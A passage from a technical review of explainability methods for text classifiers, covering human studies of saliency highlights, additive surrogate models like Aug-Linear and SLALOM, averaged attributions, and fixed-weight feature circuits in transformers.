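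Participants were most accurate with the SVM's highlights, less accurate with LIME's and least accurate with attention, and all the differences were significant. Training helped with every kind of highlight, but accuracy after training was only about 70%. BERT was a more accurate classifier than the SVM, so better predictions can't explain the advantage of the SVM's highlights.

A simpler explanation for the attention result is that attention values are never negative, so those highlights could not show which class a word supported. In a separate experiment by Lai, Liu and Tan, highlights without this information were not significantly better than no highlights. The comparison between the SVM and LIME is fairer, because both used one colour for each class.

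Interviews with 16 other participants suggest why stable highlights might help. Seven of the 12 who had seen examples memorised words or matched patterns. One reasoned, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". This reasoning is a crude linear model, and it suits an SVM, where "Chicago" counts towards "fake" in every review. With BERT, a word memorised from one review may count differently in the next.

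### How people read the colours

Readers can misjudge even an accurate score when it is shown as a colour. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) coloured the words of 150 sentences at random and asked 50 people how important particular words had been "to the model". The ratings should have depended only on the colour, but people rated short words as less important than long ones with the same colour. Sentence length and the number of sentences a person had already rated also affected the ratings. Replacing the colours with bar charts removed the effect of word length.

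How important a word seems to readers also depends on the words next to it. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 100 people on sentences from Wikipedia, using random scores for some and SHAP values for others. With random scores, a strongly coloured word on the left made the next word seem more important if the two formed a phrase, as in "New York", and less important if they did not. With SHAP values, it was the word on the right that had these effects within phrases.

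The colour of the word itself influenced the ratings far more than its neighbours did, and Jacovi and colleagues describe their result only as proof that neighbouring words have an effect. This effect also applies to linear models, where a word with the same weight and colour in two texts may seem more important in one of them.

People also tend to find reasons for whatever is highlighted. Rahimi and Jain (2022), in *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments*, showed 56 people ten reviews with the predictions of a neural sentiment classifier. The highlights marked the five words with the largest gradient scores in five of the reviews, and random words outside the top five in the rest. On average, participants accepted 4.0 of the five genuine explanations and 2.6 of the five random ones. Some may have been agreeing with the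 prediction, which was probably correct in most cases. Still, a highlight that seems reasonable is weak evidence that the classifier used those words.

Recent studies compare highlights with explanations in full sentences. For *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake reviews and had a language model write explanations in those terms. In a survey of 166 people, these explanations were rated higher than word highlights for understandability, trust and help with decisions. The survey did not test whether people could predict the classifier, and ratings can differ greatly from performance, as they did for LIME in the study of text detectors.

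Written explanations may also be too persuasive. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), 95 people judged, with GPT-4's help, whether tutors had praised students appropriately. Written reasoning, unlike highlighting, made them more likely to accept GPT-4's mistakes. It also made them less likely to reject correct advice.

### Reading a highlight on a neural prediction

Suppose SHAP gives "fresh" a score of 0.8 in a restaurant review that a classifier labels positive. The score is on the log-odds scale, the baseline is a blank text, and "fresh" occurs once. For a linear model over word counts, the reader can draw every conclusion in this table:

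| Conclusion | Is it safe for a neural model? |
|---|---|
| Of the difference between this output and the baseline output, SHAP assigns 0.8 to "fresh". | Yes, apart from sampling error, because SHAP is complete. |
| Deleting "fresh" would lower the log odds by 0.8. | No. In "superb good", deleting a word with a positive score raises the output. |
| A second "fresh" would raise the log odds. | No. A second "good" lowers the output in the same example. |
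| A word in this review with a score of 0 has no effect. | No. "Good" has a score of 0 in "not good". |
| "Fresh" counts towards "positive" in other reviews. | No. The score depends only on outputs for masked copies of this review. |

A "no" in the table means the score does not justify the conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. The score can also suggest which words to edit. In the study by Arora and colleagues, participants who could see integrated gradients lowered BERT's confidence in the same review by 16.5 points, compared with 10.7 without highlights. A reader can check the second and third conclusions by running the classifier on the edited review.

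For the last conclusion, the reader needs other reviews. They could collect 100 random reviews that contain "fresh", replace the word with a neutral one in each, and record the change in log odds. This takes 200 runs of the classifier, far fewer than the 5,000 altered copies that LIME makes by default to explain a single review. The average change shows the usual effect of "fresh", and the spread shows how much that effect depends on context. If the replacement lowers the log odds in all 100 reviews, the reader can be about 95% confident that it would do so in at least 97% of similar reviews, because $0.97^{100}\approx0.05$. The choice of neutral word can affect the result, so trying several is worthwhile.

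The result applies only to the network the reader tested. When Caraker and colleagues retrained boosted decision trees with a new random seed, the feature with the highest SHAP value changed in 68% of 77 public datasets. Neural networks also start from random values, so a team that retrains its classifier should run the test again.

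## Can a neural model be built from, or summarised by, fixed weights?

Replacing "fresh" in 100 reviews shows its usual effect on one network, but doing this for a whole vocabulary would take 200 runs of the classifier per word. In a linear model, the weights already give each word's effect. Researchers have tried to get a similar list of effects from neural networks by building classifiers that stay additive, fitting simpler models to existing networks, and averaging attributions over many texts. Others look for fixed weights between the features inside a network.

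### Building the classifier additively

Singh and Gao (2022), in *Emb-GAM*, use a language model to work out the weights of an n-gram classifier:

1. Split the text into single words, word pairs and longer n-grams.
2. Pass each n-gram $g$ through BERT on its own, without the rest of the text, and average the output over its tokens to get one vector, $\phi(g)$.
3. Add up the vectors of all the n-grams in the text.
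4. Apply one linear layer with weights $w$ to the total.

Because the last two steps are linear, the log odds split into one term per n-gram:

$$\beta_0+w\cdot\sum_g\phi(g)=\beta_0+\sum_g w\cdot\phi(g)$$

BERT is highly nonlinear, but here its input is only the n-gram, so $\phi(g)$ is the same in every text. Software can compute $w\cdot\phi(g)$ once and store it. The finished classifier is a dictionary with one number for each n-gram, and it runs without BERT.

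Singh, Askari and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training*, renamed the method Aug-Linear and compared it with ordinary n-gram models and a fine-tuned BERT. These are the accuracies on test texts:

| Classifier | Financial news | Rotten Tomatoes reviews | SST2 film reviews | Emotion in tweets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram counts | 85.0% | 75.0% | 82.8% | 89.0% | 83.0% |
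| N-gram TF-IDF | 84.9% | 75.9% | 83.4% | 89.2% | 83.4% |
| Aug-Linear, single words only | 86.4% | 76.8% | 81.7% | 87.2% | 83.0% |
| Aug-Linear | 92.8% | 81.6% | 86.9% | 89.5% | 87.7% |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 98.0% | 87.5% | 92.4% | 93.6% | 92.9% |

On average, Aug-Linear closes slightly less than half the gap between the n-gram models and BERT. It barely improves on the n-gram models for the emotion tweets, and on tweets labelled for hate speech, Emb-GAM was slightly less accurate than plain counts (72.6% against 73.5%). The average advantage over plain n-gram counts disappears with single words only, so the improvement comes from phrases.

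Ordinary n-gram models have too little data on phrases. In the financial news, 91% of three-word sequences occur only once in the training texts, so a standard model has to estimate each of their weights from a single example. Aug-Linear learns only $w$, which has as many entries as a BERT embedding, however many n-grams there are. It can also compute weights for phrases it wasn't trained on. After training on single words and word pairs from film reviews, its weights for three-word phrases had a rank correlation of 0.71 with people's ratings of those phrases, compared with 0.49 for a model trained directly on three-word counts.

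These results depend on a network that has already learned the task, because Singh and Gao fine-tuned BERT on each dataset before extracting the vectors. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell to 84.1% on financial news and 67.1% on emotion, both below the accuracy of plain n-gram counts.

The effect of a phrase can also depend on several stored weights. The pair "not bad" has a positive weight, although "not" and "bad" each have a negative one. All three weights apply to a review that contains the phrase, so the pair's weight is only part of the phrase's effect.

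Aug-Linear loses interactions between words that are too far apart to fall within one stored n-gram. Singh and colleagues also used it to predict brain activity in a person listening to stories. Two small brain regions seemed to respond when "says" occurred together with "me" or "you", which may be several places away, and a decision tree predicted the activity of these regions better than Aug-Linear did.

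A developer can recover most of the lost accuracy by using Aug-Linear when its confidence is high and BERT otherwise. When each model handled half of the texts, average accuracy was about 0.5 percentage points lower than with BERT alone. However, the texts Aug-Linear predicts with low confidence then have no fixed-weight explanation.

### Two fixed numbers per token

Aug-Linear replaces a network instead of explaining one that is already in use. For existing networks, Leemann and colleagues, who proved that certain transformers cannot be additive, propose a surrogate model called SLALOM. It gives each token $t$ a value $v(t)$ and an importance $s(t)$, and combines them with a softmax:

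$$F(t_1,\dots,t_n)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,v(t_i),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}$$

The earlier attention example with "good" and "awful" has this form. "Good" has a value of 2 and an importance of 0, and "awful" has a value of −3 and an importance of $\ln3\approx1.10$. These parameters are fixed, but each token's contribution still depends on its context.

If a model really is a SLALOM over a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, $2|V|-1$ queries are enough to recover all its parameters. A text with a single token returns that token's value, which takes $|V|$ queries. Pairing one reference token $a$ with each other token $b$ takes another $|V|-1$, and each pair gives a relative importance:

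$$e^{s(b)-s(a)}=\frac{v(a)-F(a,b)}{F(a,b)-v(b)}$$

For "good awful", this is $(2+1.75)/(-1.75+3)=3$, as it should be. A vocabulary of ten words needs 19 queries. If two tokens have the same value, pairing them gives no information about their relative importance, so $b$ must be paired with a different token. Only relative importances matter, since adding a constant to all of them leaves every $\alpha_i$ unchanged.

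This minimal procedure is numerically unstable, so Leemann and colleagues fit SLALOM in two other ways. A fast version uses random texts of two tokens each. A more precise version removes tokens from the text being explained, much as LIME does, but its numbers are fixed only within that text.

To test whether the parameters can be recovered in practice, they generated data from a known SLALOM, trained a two-layer DistilBERT on it, and fitted SLALOM to the trained network. The fitted values and importances matched the original ones well. They also removed up to ten random tokens from real texts and used a fitted SLALOM to predict the model's new output. Its squared error was up to 70% lower than the closest competitor's.

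The advantage is smaller when the task is only to rank the words. In a test that deletes words in order of their scores, SHAP and the precise version of SLALOM both averaged 0.032 (lower is better), and LIME averaged 0.094. The second number per token therefore seems to help more in predicting how far the output will move than in finding the most important words.

Leemann and colleagues also compared SLALOM's scores with the word weights of a naive Bayes model on 100 IMDB film reviews, using BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2. The average rank correlation was 0.64 for the values, 0.34 for the importances and 0.65 for a combined score, $v(t)\,e^{s(t)}$. They present the combined score as proportional to the effect of slightly reducing a token's presence. Differentiating their formula gives $\alpha_i(v(t_i)-F)$ for this effect, which is proportional to the combined score only when the output $F$ is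 zero.

A correlation of 0.65 suggests that these networks have learned much the same sentiment for individual words as a model that only counts them. Naive Bayes weights for rare words are noisy, which would lower the correlation even if the networks were linear. The fit used texts of two tokens, where a word has almost no context, so it doesn't show how far the networks rely on individual words when classifying a full review. The SPEX experiments provide more direct evidence. In them, one weight per word explained about 60% of the variation in DistilBERT's output when words were masked in long reviews.

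SLALOM cannot represent negation in general. Its output is a weighted average of token values, so it always lies between the lowest and highest values. SLALOM therefore cannot reproduce the earlier "not good" example, where the phrase scores lower than either word alone. It also ignores word order, so it gives "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" the same output. Aug-Linear can give them different outputs because it stores word pairs.

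The surrogate also suits some architectures better than others. Leemann and colleagues tested how well the importances predicted which words people had marked as relevant in restaurant reviews, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average score was 0.72 for BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, but 0.44 for Mamba, a non-transformer language model.

### Averaging attributions over many texts

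Another way to get one number per word is to compute its attribution in many texts and take the average. Suppose a classifier produces these scores in two reviews, where "good" follows "not" in the second:

| Word | Review A | Review B | Average | Average absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| tasty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The word "good" looks as irrelevant as "the" if we average each word's attributions, and the same as "tasty" if we average their absolute values, although the sign of its attribution is unpredictable. Reporting both averages would distinguish all three words.

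The average also depends on the collection of texts. If "not" precedes one "good" in four, the average is 0.5, and a collection with more complaints would probably give a lower one. In a linear model over word counts, with an empty text as the baseline, a word's average over texts that contain it once equals its weight in any collection.

Many common tools report the average absolute value of a feature's attributions. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2022) points out that local attribution methods were not designed to give a global view. *TopEx* (2023), a method for comparing models, sums a word's absolute Shapley values and can divide the total by the number of times the word occurs.

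Whether to divide by frequency makes a large difference. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, studied this with Anchors, which they used to test whether keeping one word was enough to preserve the classifier's decision while a language model replaced other words. They then ranked words in several ways. These are some of the top words for "not spam" in a set of Amazon toy reviews:

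| Ranking | Top words |
|---|---|
| Square root of the number of times the word passed the test | not, but, it, the, disappointment |
| Share of the word's occurrences that passed | narrower, tipping, expanding, mouths, stains |
| A statistical model that allows for noise in the test | not, but, disappointment, broke, small |

The count is biased towards common words, which pass by chance often enough to reach a high total, but the share is biased towards rare words, since a word that occurs once and passes once gets a perfect score.

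To compare the lists with the model's behaviour, Mor and colleagues deleted each list's top 20 words from the inputs of DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, and measured how far the probability of the class fell. The plain share did worst, and the other rankings performed similarly. *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* (van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas, 2019) had proposed the plain share and found that it did best on binary classification. That paper's test deleted the highest-ranked words within each document, so it did not penalise a ranking for favouring rare words. Deleting the same 20 words from every document does penalise such a ranking, because most documents contain none of the rare words.

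Mor and colleagues also tested whether top-ranked words have the same effect in new contexts. Adding the sentence "It is just a small item" to every toy review labelled spam lowered accuracy by 60 percentage points. With "usual" instead of "small", accuracy fell by 8 points. Adding a sentence about "classic games" to reviews labelled not spam lowered accuracy by 52 points, but "board games" had no effect. Some words can therefore shift a neural classifier's predictions toward the same label across many different texts, much like words with a large fixed weight.

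The researchers chose these words for their strong effects and put them in sentences written by hand, so the result may not hold for a typical word. The study also excluded documents longer than 200 characters, partly because each word has less influence in a longer text.

In *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions*, Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2021) checked whether their average word scores were stable across retrained models. They trained 100 classifiers on random splits of 38,760 web texts and averaged each word's integrated-gradients scores for each type of text. They kept only words that recurred in more than 60% of the runs. The top words for interactive discussions were "question", "faq" and "forum", but no word for spoken texts passed the filter.

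A keyword that recurs across training runs may still have different effects in different texts. Rönnqvist and colleagues used only the 20 highest-scoring words in each correctly classified text, so a word's average leaves out the texts where it scored low or counted against the class. They also rescaled the scores within each text, much as Javorský and colleagues did within each sentence, and did not test whether adding or removing the keywords changes a prediction.

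In *Does BERT Learn as Humans Perceive?*, Hayati, Kang and Ungar (2021) turned BERT's integrated-gradients scores into word lists for eight styles, such as politeness and joy. They labelled a text as having a style if it contained at least one word from that style's list. For most styles, lists built from words that people had highlighted in 500 texts worked better than BERT's lists. Hayati and colleagues suggest that BERT's scores are noisy for rare words and that BERT takes more context into account than people do. Either would make a single score per word less useful. However, the test compared the lists' labels with the correct labels, not with BERT's own predictions.

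Unlike averages of attributions, a linear model trained on a network's predictions is fitted to reproduce the network's output, and its agreement with the network is easy to measure. The linear student of BERT in the hotel-review experiment is one such model.

### Fixed connections inside the network

A network's parameters are constants too, so some researchers look for fixed weights between its internal features instead of between words and classes. The models they study predict the next token rather than classify text, but they use the same transformer layers.

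Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replace a transformer's feed-forward layer with a transcoder, a much wider layer trained to give the same output while keeping most of its units at zero. Each unit is an internal feature, which often responds to something recognisable, such as surnames. A feature reads from the network along one fixed vector, $e$, and writes to it along another, $d$. The direct contribution of feature $i$ to a later feature $k$ at token $t$ is

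$$z_i(t)\,(d_i\cdot e_k)$$

where $z_i(t)$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active. This has the same form as $\beta_jx_j$ in a linear model. The connection $d_i\cdot e_k$ is the same in every text, and only the activation varies. In a linear text model, however, $x_j$ is a count that anyone can check, while $z_i(t)$ is the result of everything the network has computed up to that point.

The same calculation with token embeddings gives each token in the vocabulary a fixed score for how strongly it directly activates a feature. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European surnames. This list closely resembles a table of n-gram weights.

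Few features deeper in a network are that simple. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random transcoder features from layer 15 of a language model with 410 million parameters. They found an interpretable pattern in 41 of them, but only six appeared to respond to a single token regardless of context.

Fixed connections can still help identify context-dependent features. In one case study, researchers tried to work out what a GPT-2 feature responded to without seeing any of the text. They traced its connections back to features for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket, and guessed that it detected semicolons in academic citations. They confirmed this by checking the texts that activated the feature most strongly. They also used activations from particular texts, so the fixed connections were not enough on their own.

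The method relies on transcoders, which only approximate the layers they replace, and it takes the attention weights as given, although these change with the text. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) developed a similar approach in parallel. Their approach makes the calculation strictly linear through the feed-forward layers and through the part of attention that copies information between tokens.

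Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, tested how much can be learned from the fixed connections alone. Their method, WeightLens, finds the tokens with unusually strong connections to a feature, then runs the model to check that each token activates it. For context-independent features, its descriptions were as good as or better than those from existing methods, which need a large dataset and a second language model. For other features, strong connections could be misleading, and *Circuit Insights* introduces a separate method that uses activations.

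One reason is that a network has far more features than dimensions to store them in, so some connections are by-products of this compression. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic, avoids the problem by drawing a separate graph of contributions for each prompt, but each graph is again a local explanation. The study also averages contributions over a dataset, but these averages often differ substantially from the raw connection weights, so they depend on the choice of texts.

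*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) measured these by-products in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" raised the score of "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never followed "IN" in the training text. The connection adds the same amount to that score every time, but the rest of the network usually makes "utions" so unlikely that even this large fixed weight barely changes its probability.

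Written out in full, the small model has about 331 million such connections. Removing the 70% with the least effect on the output raised the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, by only about 0.01, compared with a training loss of about 3.3. But nearly half of the connections in a random sample improved predictions on average. The researchers estimate that keeping 2.4% of all connections would preserve 90% of the total benefit. That is still about eight million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model.

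Even without these by-products, internal features interact when they feed into the same neuron. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measured this in a small story-writing model, using crosscoders, which extract one set of features from many layers at once. On average, the largest feature supplied only 30% of a neuron's input. Keeping just that feature at each neuron of one layer retained 10% of the performance achieved with the full set. Adding a penalty on interactions when training the crosscoder raised this to 63%.

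Changing how the language model is trained may help more. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) forced most of a model's weights to be zero during training. The circuits, or parts of the model needed for simple tasks, were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar loss. Making the weights sparser reduced the model's abilities, though the trade-off was milder in larger models. Turner and colleagues cite a replication which found that these small circuits can misrepresent what the model computes.
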